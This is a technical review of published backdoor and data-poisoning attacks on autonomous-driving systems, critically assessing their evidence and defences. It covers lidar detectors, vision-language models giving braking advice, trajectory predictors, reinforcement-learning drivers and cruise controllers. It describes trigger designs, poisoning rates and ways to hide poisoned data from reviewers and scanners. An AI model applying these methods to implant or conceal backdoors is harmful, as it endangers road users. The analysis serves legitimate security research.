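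In the basic version, the researchers added the object to cars in recorded scans and deleted those cars' label boxes. A reviewer could notice the unlabelled cars. In the stealthier version, they left the real cars unchanged and added clusters of points that look like a car to the network but not to a person. They placed the object on top of each cluster and gave the cluster no box. When 50 online participants looked for vehicles in such scans, they recognised the fake ones in only 13.5% of their observations.

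Zhang and colleagues poisoned 14% of the training scans. They then drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards a black saloon, from 30 metres away to 5 metres, approaching from behind and from both sides. The share of scans in which the detector missed the saloon, in per cent:

| Object on the saloon's roof | Scans | Basic version | Stealthier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo bag, 1.1 m long | 187 | 96 | 94 |
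| Cargo bag, 10 cm out of place | 427 | 92 | 89 |
| Cargo bag, saloon moving | 256 | 95 | 93 |
| Exercise ball | 130 | 97 | 89 |
| Exercise ball, another car passing | 177 | 92 | 90 |
| Cardboard box instead of the bag | 194 | 76 | 68 |
| Suitcase instead of the bag | 191 | 76 | 65 |

These are far more measurements than most physical tests provide, but they aren't independent trials. At ten scans a second, a common rate for lidar, 187 scans would cover about 19 seconds of driving. The paper gives neither speeds nor lighting, although lighting matters less to lidar than to a camera. The researchers recorded only the detector's output and did not connect it to the brakes. They also don't report how a detector without the backdoor handled the saloon with a bag on its roof, so some of the misses may have come from the bag's unusual shape.

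More varied training data only partly prevented the attack. The researchers added scans of correctly labelled cars with various objects on their roofs, matching the number of poisoned scans, and the attack success rate fell from 94% to 77%.

### A small sign in the rear window

*MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2026) replaced a metre-long bag, which is easy to see, with a metal plate of about 20 × 30 cm, disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign in the rear window. The AAAI 2026 paper presents an attack but tests no defence.

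Car windows return few laser points, so a reflective plate stands out. Lidar also records how bright each returning point is, and the researchers wanted their simulated plate to match the real one. They started from a standard formula for light scattered by a rough surface:

R = (ρ/π) · (A + B · max(0, cos Δφ) · sin α · tan β)

Here ρ is the share of light that the surface scatters, and A and B depend on its roughness. α and β are the larger and smaller of the incoming and outgoing angles, and Δφ is the difference between the compass directions of the incoming and outgoing light. Recorded scans do not show these angles, so Chaturvedi and colleagues averaged over them and obtained R ≈ (ρ/π) · (A + 4B/3π).

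That average seems wrong for lidar. The laser and its detector sit almost side by side, so the light the detector picks up returns along almost the same path, and cos Δφ is close to 1. The researchers averaged over all directions, which gives 1/π and makes the roughness term about a third of its proper size.

The mistake may hardly matter in practice. On MVX-Net, a detector that combines camera and lidar data, the attack succeeded 95.9% of the time with the calculated brightness, 91.8% with random brightness and 81.6% with none. These percentages match 47, 45 and 40 successes out of 49. If those are the actual counts, each test used only 49 of the roughly 500 real recordings, and the attack succeeded on two more recordings with the calculated brightness than with random brightness.

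The paint made a larger difference. A plate coated with titanium dioxide, a white pigment, reached 95.9%, compared with 78.4% for copper, 37.3% for aluminium and about 50% for paper imitations.

On three lidar-only detectors, success rates ranged from 90.2% to 94.0%. Most of the tests aimed to shrink the box around the car rather than remove it. This is less dangerous than a missed car, because the planner still receives a box showing that something is there. In a separate test on one detector, the boxes disappeared 95.3% of the time. All these results cover only detector output, and no vehicle reacted to it.

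The paper also reports that the earlier method by Zhang and colleagues succeeded only 34% to 43% of the time with the small plate as the trigger. The original attack used bulky objects, so this result shows that the method works poorly with a small, flat trigger, not that the original attack was weak.

### Balloons, footballs and fluorescent ink

Everyday objects can also trigger backdoors in models that give driving advice in words. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, trained two such models to recommend sudden braking or acceleration when a particular object appeared. They used an image editor to add the object to 3,000 street scenes and paired each edited scene with its original. Models trained without the originals gave the dangerous advice on almost every image.

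The researchers then tested one model, LLaVA-1.5, on real photographs that they had taken themselves or found online. They used 25 pictures of a traffic cone, 25 of a football and 100 of people holding red balloons. The model advised sudden acceleration in 92% of the balloon pictures. Across all objects and both kinds of advice, the rates ranged from 65% to 92%. The two lowest rates, 65% and 70%, cannot come from sets of 25 pictures, where every rate would be a multiple of 4%.

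The model also gave the dangerous advice on some ordinary images with no balloon, 1.1% of them in one table and 0.3% in another. If a car queried the model once a second, it would get this advice every 90 seconds to six minutes on average, and test drivers would probably notice. Further training on 3,000 clean images almost eliminated the football attack. Ni and colleagues consider this retraining unrealistic for a company that relies on someone else's model, but TuSimple's training set contains more than 3,000 images.

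Other researchers have looked for triggers better suited to roads. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses graffiti, because rigid patches look unnatural in street scenes. *FIGhost* uses fluorescent ink and includes a test on real traffic signs 60 cm wide, with the camera and an ultraviolet lamp 5 metres away. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about a third of a second, so the lamp would have to work from much further away to affect most of the car's approach to a sign.

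The conditions of the five physical tests differ widely:

| Test | Amount of data | Distance | Speed and light | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cones, Han and colleagues | Number of runs not given | Several, without figures | Not given | A small vehicle left the road |
| Roof objects, Zhang and colleagues | 130 to 427 scans per condition | 30 m to 5 m | Not given | Detector output |
| Window sign, Chaturvedi and colleagues | About 500 recordings, perhaps 49 per test | Varied | Outdoors; no speed given | Detector output |
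| Everyday objects, Ni and colleagues | 25, 25 and 100 photographs | Varied | Still pictures | Written advice |
| Fluorescent signs, *FIGhost* | 104 images | 5 m | Fixed camera, 1,000 lux | Detector output and written answers |

### When a real trigger works less well

Physical triggers worked better than digital ones in some of these tests, although researchers generally expect the opposite. The exercise ball hid the real saloon in 97% of scans, compared with 92% of the cars in recorded street scenes. The balloon did slightly better in real photographs than in edited ones, where it scored 89.5%. The physical scenes were probably easier. The saloon, for instance, was never more than 30 metres away, while recorded streets also contain distant and partly hidden cars.

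The attack succeeds less often when the real trigger differs from the one the network learned, as happened when a cardboard box replaced the cargo bag. Distance alone can make the trigger look different. An object w metres wide at a distance of d metres appears about f·w/d pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, a cone 30 cm wide appears 30 pixels wide at 10 metres and 6 pixels wide at 50 metres. If software shrinks the image to half its width before detection, the cone at 50 metres is 3 pixels wide.

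Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, measured this problem on everyday photographs. They trained an object detector with a 50-pixel trigger in the top-left corner. The trigger worked 87% of the time at the same size and place, and less often at other sizes. Position mattered even more, and triggers of 10 to 40 pixels worked about 4% of the time on average across 144 positions in the image.

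An attacker can prepare for changes in the trigger's appearance by varying it during training. Liu, Qiao and colleagues photographed a mug from several angles and used it as a trigger at different sizes and positions. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) also varies the trigger's size to imitate distance. Both methods made the backdoor more robust, but the attacker has to anticipate the conditions in which the backdoor will operate.

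The car's motion also blurs the image. When a camera moves forward at v metres per second, an object x metres to the side and d metres ahead shifts across the image by about f·x·v/d² pixels per second. With the same camera at 20 metres per second, a cone 3 metres to the side and 10 metres ahead shifts by 600 pixels per second. A 10-millisecond exposure would smear it over 6 pixels, a fifth of its width. Han and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do not say how fast their vehicles drove, so their results do not show how much blur would stop a trigger from working.

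A car also scans the same object many times. If a backdoored detector misses the car ahead in 96% of scans, and each scan is independent, it still has a 71% chance of detecting that car at least once in 30 scans (1 − 0.96³⁰ ≈ 0.71). Tracking software might discard a single detection as noise. At the cardboard box's 76% miss rate, the detector would detect the car about seven times in 30 scans, and the software would be less likely to discard those detections. Real errors tend to cluster, so tests need to include the tracker to find out what the car would do.

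Zhang and colleagues suggest combining several sensors (sensor fusion) as a defence, because a camera or radar might detect a car that the lidar detector misses. The MVX-Net result shows that this defence depends on how the developer combines the sensors. The network received an unaltered camera image in which the car was plainly visible, but the backdoor still worked because the attacker had poisoned the data used to train the network to combine camera and lidar. A separate camera detector, trained on data from another source, would not have learned to ignore the car. None of these physical tests included such an independent check.

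### Attacks that need no backdoor

Someone at the roadside could cover a stop sign, paint over a lane line, or print a pattern that fools a network with no backdoor. *DARTS* (2018) reports success rates above 90% for altered signs in drive-by tests, averaged over three runs. For *ShapeShifter* (2018), researchers drove towards an altered stop sign from about 60 metres away, at 8 to 24 km/h. The detector found nothing at the sign in 214 of 405 video frames.

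Such patterns can also fail. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) found that printed signs did not fool a detector, probably because the distance to the camera kept changing. Pattern strength may explain some of the disagreement with *ShapeShifter*, whose drive-by results cover only its strongest patterns because the weaker ones had done poorly indoors.

The objection is convincing for an attacker who wants to cause one accident at one junction. Unlike covering the sign, a backdoor would require access to the training data or the model long beforehand, and the attacker would have to hope that the right car came past.

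For an attacker who wants to affect many vehicles or choose when the attack happens, a backdoor is more useful than specially made patterns or carefully placed objects. Every car that runs the poisoned network has the same weakness, and an ordinary object can trigger it in many places. Han and colleagues argue that printed patterns meant to fool lane detectors look strange and may work on one road but fail on another. Zhang and colleagues make a similar case for lidar, where earlier attacks needed a specially shaped object or several objects in positions calculated for one scene. Neither group tested those alternatives on its own vehicles, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

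The trigger can also look normal to people. Human drivers would notice and report a missing stop sign, but few would report a car with luggage on its roof. After a crash, investigators might remove the luggage before testing the detector, and so find nothing wrong with it.

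## Planners, driving agents and controllers: experiments in simulation

The later stages of a driving system take in the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles rather than pictures, and produce a predicted path, a route, or a command to steer, accelerate or brake. The way another vehicle moves can trigger a backdoor in one of these stages. The attacker then needs only a car to set it off, and the manoeuvre leaves nothing at the roadside for an investigator to find.

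As with stickers, the attacker pairs the trigger with a wrong output during training. A prediction network learns from examples that show a few seconds of past movement and what happened next, so the attacker changes one vehicle's past and another's future. A driving agent trained by reinforcement learning relies on rewards, so the attacker rewards a dangerous action taken after the trigger manoeuvre. A conventional controller has only a few adjustable numbers, which engineers often calculate from recorded drives, so the attacker alters the recordings.

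### Measuring a wrong path

Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and true positions over T time steps, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. If p̂ₜ is the predicted position at step t and pₜ the true one, ADE = (1/T) Σ |p̂ₜ − pₜ| and FDE = |p̂_T − p_T|.

Suppose a car drives straight ahead at 10 metres per second, so that after one, two and three seconds it is at (10, 0), (20, 0) and (30, 0). A network predicts (10, 1), (20, 2) and (30, 6). The errors are 1, 2 and 6 metres, which gives an ADE of 3 metres and an FDE of 6. A second network predicts (13, 0), (23, 0) and (33, 0). Its ADE is also 3 metres, but it predicts that the car will stay in its lane, while the first network predicts that it will move into the next one. A planner might brake hard for the first prediction and not react to the second.

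The collision rate is the share of runs with a collision, so two such runs out of 40 give a rate of 5%. Measuring it requires a closed-loop test.

### Predicting other cars' paths

*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of movement trigger on one prediction network, Autobot, using nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. The attacker always wanted the network to predict that a particular car would brake. Without poisoning, the network's predicted paths were off by 3.5 metres on average (average displacement error, ADE) and by 7.8 metres at the end of the path (final displacement error, FDE).

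The table shows how far the predictions were from the attacker's chosen path when the trigger was present. A low number means a successful attack. For a network not trained on the braking trigger, the ADE would be about 8.4 metres and the FDE about 21 metres.

| Trigger | ADE / FDE at 10% poisoning, m | ADE / FDE at 30% poisoning, m |
|---|---|---|
| A car 25 m ahead | 5.6 / 12.9 | about 3.4 / 6 |
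| A car 25 m behind | 5.9 / 13.7 | about 3.4 / 6 |
| A car that brakes, at any position | 6.4 / 15 | 4.1 / 8.8 |
| A car that slows, speeds up and slows again | not stated | 2.9 / 4.9 |
| Two cars that move in step | 2.9 / 8.4 | 2.4 / 8.2 |

Position alone makes a poor trigger because ordinary cars often occupy the same spot. The network cannot distinguish these harmless cases from the attacker's, so its average displacement error (ADE) on clean data rose to 3.9 metres. Using braking as the trigger raised this error further, to more than 5 metres at 30% poisoning, which a developer would probably notice. The slow-fast-slow pattern is rare in the recordings, and the network learned it with much less damage to its normal predictions.

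Messaoud and colleagues consider the two cars moving in step a very effective trigger. The average error supports this, but the final error, 8.2 metres, is larger than for a single car at a fixed position. The attacker also has to coordinate two cars.

The researchers therefore concentrated on a combined trigger, a car that brakes at a particular position relative to the target car, whose path the network predicts. Poisoning 5% of the training data was enough to implant the backdoor. With the trigger present, the average distance between the predicted and true paths rose from 3.5 to 6.7 metres. The braking car could even be behind the target, where it should have little influence on how the target drives.

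A backdoor could be harder to detect in a network that predicts several possible paths. The usual error measures count only the path closest to the true one, so a backdoor that changed only the others would not affect the score. A cautious planner might still brake for one of the changed paths.

*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* also proposes a way to find the poisoned examples. The defender groups recorded futures with similar paths and inspects a few from each group. Inspecting fewer than 200 of 9,041 examples gives a 99% chance of seeing a poisoned one, even if only 5% are poisoned. But simple random sampling does as well by that standard, because the chance that 90 random examples are all clean is 0.95⁹⁰, or just under 1%. Grouping could still help at lower poisoning rates, or by making odd paths easier to recognise.

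### Bending the road to hide the poison

In *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023) bent the road on the map in poisoned training examples so that the malicious path appeared to follow its lane. Otherwise, a reviewer might notice a car suddenly swerving off its lane. The trigger is a small change in the recent movement of the car nearest the autonomous vehicle.

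They tested eight prediction networks on nuScenes and Argoverse, another collection of recorded drives. They counted an attack as successful if the backdoored network's error exceeded a clean network's by more than 1 metre on the same input. They chose 1 metre because a car 1.7 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.7 metres wide, has that much space on each side. Comparing the two networks separates the backdoor's effect from any error that the unusual movement causes by itself, but it does not check whether the backdoored network predicted the path the attacker wanted.

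At 5% poisoning, between 74% and 91% of attacks on the six networks in the main test succeeded, measured by average displacement error (ADE). The attack worked best on a network called HiVT, whose ADE rose only from 0.66 to 0.75 metres on clean data but reached 3.67 metres with the trigger. But in one test on another network, MMTransformer, the error on clean data more than doubled, from 0.70 to 1.56 metres, and a developer who knew the published benchmark score would have seen that something was wrong.

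The results for higher poisoning rates are doubtful. For all four Argoverse networks, the success rates at 10%, 20% and 50% poisoning match those for two, three and four attacking cars to two decimal places. Two separate experiments are unlikely to produce the same twelve figures, so one set was probably copied by mistake. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues did not test 30% poisoning, so their results can't be compared directly with the Autobot results at that rate.

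Both studies measured predictions on recorded traffic and stopped there. They had no planner that could act on a wrong prediction or disregard it.

### A planner that takes the wrong route

In *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2024) attacked planners directly, although for robots rather than cars. These planners receive a map, a starting point and a goal. The trigger is a small object drawn on the map, such as a square of a particular colour.

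A wrong route is harder to specify than a wrong label, so the researchers used a small formal language with three terms. "Reach" requires the robot to enter a region within a time window, "avoid" requires it to stay out, and "stay" requires it to remain inside. Each term produces a score that is positive when the route meets the requirement. For "stay", the score is −max P(s) over the time window, where P(s) is the distance from position s to the region's edge, counted as negative inside the region. If a robot is 2, 1 and 3 metres inside at three successive steps, its P values are −2, −1 and −3, so its score is 1. If it strays half a metre outside at any step, the score becomes −0.5.

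Training can raise this score for maps that contain the trigger while keeping routes normal on other maps. Xiong and Jagannathan used this training to trap a robot in one area, send it to the wrong place or make it go back and forth to waste energy. In a second version, the attacker poisoned only 5% of the training data. Across both versions and all test collections, the planners followed the attacker's instructions on 94% to 99% of unseen maps with the trigger. Their ordinary routes became at most about 3% longer.

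Fine-tuning on clean data weakened the backdoor only slightly, and it still worked 85% to 92% of the time. These figures are for planned routes. The researchers also showed a robot following such a route in the physics simulator MuJoCo, but they did not measure how often it would escape or collide.

### A driver trained to crash

A reinforcement-learning agent makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects its next input. In *Don't Watch Me* (Yu and Liu, 2022), the attacker controls the agent's entire training. The agent drives in highway-env, a simple traffic simulator, and chooses among five actions: move left, move right, cruise, speed up or slow down. Its inputs are numbers rather than images, and they give the positions, speeds and headings of the agent and up to six cars ahead.

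In one trigger, a car starts 30 to 60 metres ahead of the victim, in the lane to the right. It moves in front of the victim while accelerating to 25 metres per second, holds that speed briefly, then returns to its lane and slows to 20. During training, for a limited time after this sequence, the agent receives more reward for closing the gap to the car in front and the most for crashing.

Yu and Liu tried this on three networks. One has a memory of earlier moments, another can concentrate on the most relevant cars, and their own design does both. An attack succeeded if the agent crashed within a set time after the trigger. Results in per cent:

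| Scenario | Memory only | Attention only | Both | Collisions of the combined network without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, first trigger | 39 | 4 | 100 | 4 |
| Highway, second trigger | 33 | 5 | 100 | 2 |
| Overtaking on a two-way road | 64 | 0 | 100 | 4 |
| Roundabout | 79 | 31 | 98.5 | 24 |

The more capable network was easier to attack because it could recognise both where the attacker's car was and how it had moved. The study's claim of a success rate above 98.5% applies only to that network.

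The study does not test how a clean agent responds to the same manoeuvre. The results for the attention-only network partly make up for this. It crashed after only 4% or 5% of the highway triggers, so the manoeuvre itself need not cause a crash. The roundabout result is harder to interpret because even the clean version of the combined network crashed in 20% of ordinary runs, which is too often for use on a road.

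Two methods that look for unusual groups in a network's internal signals failed to separate 494 poisoned moments from about 23,500 clean ones. They examine each moment alone, while the trigger appears only across a sequence of moments.

### Logic that describes two cars

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, uses "reach", "avoid" and "stay" to describe the trigger rather than the wrong route. Temporal logic is a formal notation for statements about time, with terms such as "eventually" and "always". The trigger might be two cars passing the victim together, which means that each must eventually reach an area ahead of the victim within the same few seconds.

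The researchers let simulated cars drive by simple rules and scored how well their paths matched this description. If the score was not positive, they changed the starting positions and speeds and tried again. They then added the successful manoeuvres to the training data, together with a dangerous action for the victim and a false reward. The attacker controls the data but not the training method.

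An agent that had learned to turn left when two cars passed also turned left when only one passed. The researchers therefore added near misses, traffic that resembles the trigger, to the training data, paired with the correct action. After this change, the agent's failure rate in near-miss runs fell from between 78% and 100% to at most 13%. The near misses serve much the same purpose as the correctly labelled trigger images in VillainNet.

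The tests ran in a closed loop in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with 10% of the data poisoned. The main measure was the share of runs in which the agent failed to reach its destination. For an agent trained with an algorithm called Coptidice and a sudden left turn as the dangerous action, the failure rates were:

- 100% on all three levels of difficulty when two cars passed together.
- 89% to 100% when one car passed and another overtook.
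- 56% to 90% when one car braked suddenly and another overtook.

The lowest figure, 56%, comes from the hardest maps, where the same agent failed 21% of the time without the trigger. The paper's two main tables differ on which of the other results belong to the medium maps and which to the hard ones.

The attack did not work on every agent, contrary to the paper's statement that the backdoor succeeded with all three main algorithms. On the hardest maps, an agent that learned by imitating recorded drives failed 35% of the time without the trigger and 31% with it.

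Smoothing the recorded paths before training reduced the failure rate from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the backdoor was meant to cause sudden braking, but did not change it when the backdoor was meant to cause a left turn.

The paper describes its agents as end-to-end drivers, but in MetaDrive they received ready-made features from the simulator rather than raw sensor data, so the trigger never had to pass through a camera, detector or tracker.

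None of these experiments used a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into driving commands. The vision-language models in the reflection attack did not drive a simulated car.

### Resonance in a cruise controller

The final stage of a driving system is often a short formula rather than a neural network. In *BADControl*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues planted hidden behaviour in such formulas. This stretches the usual meaning of a backdoor, because a formula has no learned layers to hide one in.

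The attacks targeted two standard types of controller, PID and LQR. A PID controller uses the error e, for instance the difference between the actual and desired gap to the car ahead. Its command is Kp·e + Ki·(the sum of past errors) + Kd·(the rate of change of the error), where Kp, Ki and Kd are constants. An LQR controller multiplies a longer list of measurements, such as gap, relative speed and acceleration, by a set of constants. Engineers can calculate the constants for both types from recorded drives.

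The attack works like pushing a swing. A small push at the right rhythm builds up a large movement, while pushes at other rhythms do little. Engineers describe a controlled system by its gain, the factor by which it enlarges an oscillation at each frequency. If G(ω) is the system's response at frequency ω, the highest gain over all frequencies is the H∞ norm:

‖G‖∞ = max over ω of σ(G(ω))

Here σ is the largest factor by which G(ω) can amplify an incoming signal. The attacker alters the recordings so that the constants calculated from them raise this peak. Each altered value must stay within ε of the original, only part of the data may change, and the resulting controller must remain stable. The controller behaves normally until someone supplies an oscillation at the right frequency. The attacker needs access to the recordings, a model of the vehicle and knowledge of how the engineers calculate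 the constants.

For one cruise controller, the trigger frequency was 0.55 radians per second, or one cycle about every 11 seconds. The attacker drives ahead of the victim, with an uninvolved car between them, and slows down and speeds up at that rhythm. The middle car's ordinary cruise control copies the movement. The victim reacts too strongly and too late, and hits the middle car while the attacker drives on.

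### Crashes in CARLA and in the laboratory

Burbano and colleagues tested this in closed loop in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, at speeds from 72 to 104 km/h. When the attacker's acceleration and braking peaked at no more than 3 metres per second squared, the victim crashed in 33% of runs with the PID controller and 78% with the LQR controller. At peaks of 3.5 to 5, it crashed every time with either controller. Cars with clean controllers never crashed under the same manoeuvres. These clean runs are a better experimental control than the reinforcement-learning studies had, and they link the crashes to the altered constants.

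The attacker didn't have to keep a perfect rhythm. Moderate random errors in the manoeuvre left the number of crashes unchanged, and larger errors cut it to about 60%.

In a second test, the controller kept the car in its lane, and the trigger was an oscillating error in the car's measured position. The paper suggests that patches on the road could cause such an error. It measures the result by how far the car crosses the lane line:

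encroachment = (largest sideways deviation − 0.755 m) / 2.09 m

The car is 2.09 metres wide and touches the line after drifting 0.755 metres from the centre. The scores give the share of the car's width that crossed the line, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The backdoored PID controller scored 62%, or 1.3 metres, and the LQR controller 43%. The clean controllers scored 0% only because the researchers had chosen a trigger just strong enough to bring a clean car to the line.

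Road patches would also work at only some speeds. If they are 40 metres apart, a car crosses one every 2 seconds at 20 metres per second, but every 4 seconds at 10 metres per second. The car might not react to the lower frequency.

The researchers repeated the cruise-control attack with two small robots travelling at 1 metre per second. The following robot crashed in half the runs when the leader varied its speed by 0.25 metres per second, and in every run when the leader varied it by 0.5 or more. With a clean controller, it never crashed. The resonance therefore also occurs with real sensors and motors. However, the test had no middle vehicle, so it did not reproduce the part of the plan that lets the attacker escape the collision.

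The researchers used Acero, a program that searches for dangerous manoeuvres, to see whether testing would reveal the weakness. It found one crash in 30 runs with the PID controller and none in 30 with the LQR controller. Acero searches for manoeuvres that bring the cars closer at every step, but this trigger requires them to drift apart first. A more natural test would feed the controller oscillations at many frequencies and measure the gain. The paper doesn't report whether that gain would have stood out from a clean controller's.

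### A defence with a proof

The first defence, regularisation, penalises large values while the engineers calculate the constants. The published peak gains, converted here from decibels into plain factors, show that its success varied:

| Controller | Peak gain after the attack | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Cruise control, LQR | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Lane keeping, PID | 2.5 | 1.5 |
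| Lane keeping, LQR | 1.9 | 1.0 |

With a PID controller, a strong enough penalty will always suppress the resonance, because it pushes all three constants towards zero. But a controller with constants of zero does nothing, so engineers have to limit the penalty to keep the constants well away from zero. With an LQR controller, the penalty can fail completely, because it acts on intermediate quantities and not on the final constants.

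The second defence comes with a proof, but only for LQR controllers. It starts from the idea that the defender has only the possibly poisoned recordings, yet knows that the true ones cannot be far away. If the attacker changed no value by more than ε, the true recordings lie somewhere within ε of those in hand. The defender therefore looks for constants that perform well on the available data and keep the peak gain below a chosen limit γ for every possible version of the data in that range:

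minimise the control cost L(K), subject to ‖G‖∞ ≤ γ for every alteration Δ with |Δ| ≤ ε

There are infinitely many possible alterations, so a computer cannot check them one by one. Burbano and colleagues use the matrix S-lemma, a result from control theory, to replace the conditions for all of them with a single matrix inequality that standard software can solve. Any controller the software finds has a peak gain below γ, however the attacker placed the alterations.

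The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The defender's ε must be at least as large as the biggest alteration. An attacker who changes even one value by more falls outside the proof.
- The car must behave approximately as a linear system near its normal operating speed. Hard braking and skidding may not fit.
- The controller must have measurements of every quantity in the model.
- A solution must exist. A larger ε or a smaller γ makes the conditions harder to meet, and a cautious defender may find no controller that satisfies them.

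The proof limits the gain but does not rule out a crash. If γ is 2, a sustained oscillation can at most double, which may still be too much when the gap is short. The PID cruise controller crashed in every run with strong acceleration even though its peak gain was only 1.5, so γ may have to be quite low. According to the paper, the attacker caused no crashes in several simulations with this defence.

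### From the simulator to the road

The studies differ in what they let the backdoor affect:

| Study | Target | Data or simulator | Closed loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaoud and colleagues | Prediction network | nuScenes recordings | No |
| Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | Eight prediction networks | nuScenes and Argoverse recordings | No |
| Xiong and Jagannathan | Robot path planners | Maps; MuJoCo demonstration | Not for the measured results |
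| Yu and Liu | Reinforcement-learning driver | highway-env | Yes |
| *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks* | Reinforcement-learning drivers | MetaDrive | Yes |
| Burbano and colleagues | PID and LQR controllers | CARLA; small robots | Yes |

None of the attacked models was a supernet, so it is unknown whether an attacker could confine a movement trigger to one subnetwork of a planner, as VillainNet does with a coloured square.

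A real attacker would also have to perform the trigger manoeuvre in ordinary traffic, preferably without breaking the law. The highway manoeuvre in *Don't Watch Me* stays within the simulated speed limits, but the attacker must be within half a metre per second (about 2 km/h) of the right speed at set moments. Software could do that more easily than a human driver. The simulator also gives the victim car the attacker's exact speed, which real sensors would have to measure accurately enough.

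The cruise-control trigger is less precise but much easier to see. If the acceleration follows a smooth wave with a peak of 5 metres per second squared and a cycle of 11 seconds, the attacker's speed changes by about 65 km/h between its highest and lowest points. A driver who did this repeatedly on a motorway would alarm other people and could be committing an offence. At a peak of 2.5, the change is still about 33 km/h. The middle car must also copy the movement, and a human driver there might leave a larger gap or change lanes instead.

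Ordinary traffic might also trigger some of these backdoors. Cars in a queue slow down and speed up in waves, and a cruise controller with a strong resonance could overreact to these waves. A developer might then notice the fault during long test drives in heavy traffic.

Simulations also leave out safety systems that do not depend on the compromised part. Many cars have automatic emergency braking, which can act when a collision is close, whatever the cruise controller commands. In the crash that *BADControl* describes in detail, the victim was travelling 19.5 km/h, or 5.4 metres per second, faster than the car it hit. Suppose an independent system needs half a second to react and then slows the victim by 6 metres per second squared more than the car ahead. The gap would shrink by 2.7 metres before braking began and by another 2.4 during braking, about 5 metres in all. The desired gap in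 that run was 15 metres, so such a system, which the simulation did not include, might have prevented the crash if it had started in time.

Emergency braking would help less against the sudden left turn in MetaDrive or the drift across a lane line, because the danger comes from the side. Preventing these maneuvers would require a separate check on steering commands, with its own measurement of where the road is.

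## Searching for a hidden backdoor: cost and scanner performance

A developer who suspects a backdoor in a downloaded supernet may test many subnetworks without finding it, because an attack like VillainNet leaves most of them nearly normal. The developer also doesn't know the trigger and has to search for it in every subnetwork tested. The claim that VillainNet makes testing take 66 times as much work covers only the choice of subnetworks and applies only if the tester already has the trigger.

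### Where the figure of 66 comes from

To measure detectability, Oygenblik and colleagues drew 1,000 subnetworks at random after each attack and recorded the attack success rate of each. They subtracted the average rate in a clean supernet, 3.34%, and divided the result by the standard deviation of the 1,000 rates, which measures how widely they vary:

Z = (attack success rate − 3.34%) / standard deviation

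A subnetwork counts as detectable if its Z is above 2. Attack granularity (φ) is the share of sampled subnetworks that are detectable, so a stealthy attack has a low φ. A tester who draws subnetworks at random needs 1/φ draws on average to find a detectable one. Ordinary poisoning made all 1,000 sampled subnetworks detectable, so one draw would be enough.

The researchers applied this measure to the same twelve attacks on traffic signs that they used to compare distance measures. The first four columns of the table come from the paper. The last two, derived from its data, give the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of success and the attack success rate above which a subnetwork counts as detectable.

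| Target and distance | Detectable, out of 1,000 | Share, % | Draws on average | Draws for a 95% chance | Detectable above, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, none | 10 | 1.0 | 100 | 299 | 9.4 |
| Smallest, FLOP | 44 | 4.4 | 22.7 | 67 | 5.0 |
| Smallest, edit | 6 | 0.6 | 167 | 498 | 4.9 |
| Smallest, shared-parameter | 13 | 1.3 | 76.9 | 229 | 5.2 |
| Medium, none | 46 | 4.6 | 21.7 | 64 | 14.2 |
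| Medium, FLOP | 67 | 6.7 | 14.9 | 44 | 11.4 |
| Medium, edit | 32 | 3.2 | 31.2 | 93 | 7.6 |
| Medium, shared-parameter | 28 | 2.8 | 35.7 | 106 | 9.4 |
| Largest, none | 43 | 4.3 | 23.3 | 69 | 11.7 |
| Largest, FLOP | 66 | 6.6 | 15.2 | 44 | 4.1 |
| Largest, edit | 36 | 3.6 | 27.8 | 82 | 4.6 |
| Largest, shared-parameter | 4 | 0.4 | 250 | 748 | 4.1 |

The average number of draws across the twelve attacks is 66, but the two hardest, at 250 and 167 draws, account for more than half of the total. The median is about 30. The average share of detectable subnetworks, 3.3%, also corresponds to 30 draws.

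The average of 66 is correct for a tester who is equally likely to face any of the twelve attacks. But a real attacker would have no reason to choose among them at random and could use the stealthiest one.

Average numbers of draws also understate the effort needed for a reliable test, because an unlucky tester needs many more. If each draw has a chance φ of finding a detectable subnetwork, the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit is

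n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − φ)

This gives about 90 draws at a share of 3.3% and about 750 at 0.4%. A tester who stopped after 66 draws would have a 99% chance of success against the attack on the medium subnetwork with FLOP distance, but only 23% against the attack on the largest subnetwork with shared-parameter distance.

The figure of 250 is imprecise because it depends on only four subnetworks. Four hits in 1,000 draws are compatible with a true share between about 0.1% and 1%, or an average of 100 to 900 draws per hit. The average could also be higher than 250 for other backdoors. Oygenblik and colleagues used one value of the constant p, which sets the weight of the backdoor in training, throughout their evaluation, and they advise attackers who want a more selective backdoor to raise p.

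### A threshold that changes with the attack

The threshold for a detectable subnetwork is 3.34% plus two standard deviations, so it is low when the sampled rates are close together. For two of the attacks on the largest subnetwork, it is 4.1%. A subnetwork at that threshold would give the attacker's label to about 41 of 1,000 signs with the trigger, compared with 33 for a clean one. A difference that small could easily be due to chance in a test of that size, and the backdoor would be almost useless to the attacker in such a subnetwork.

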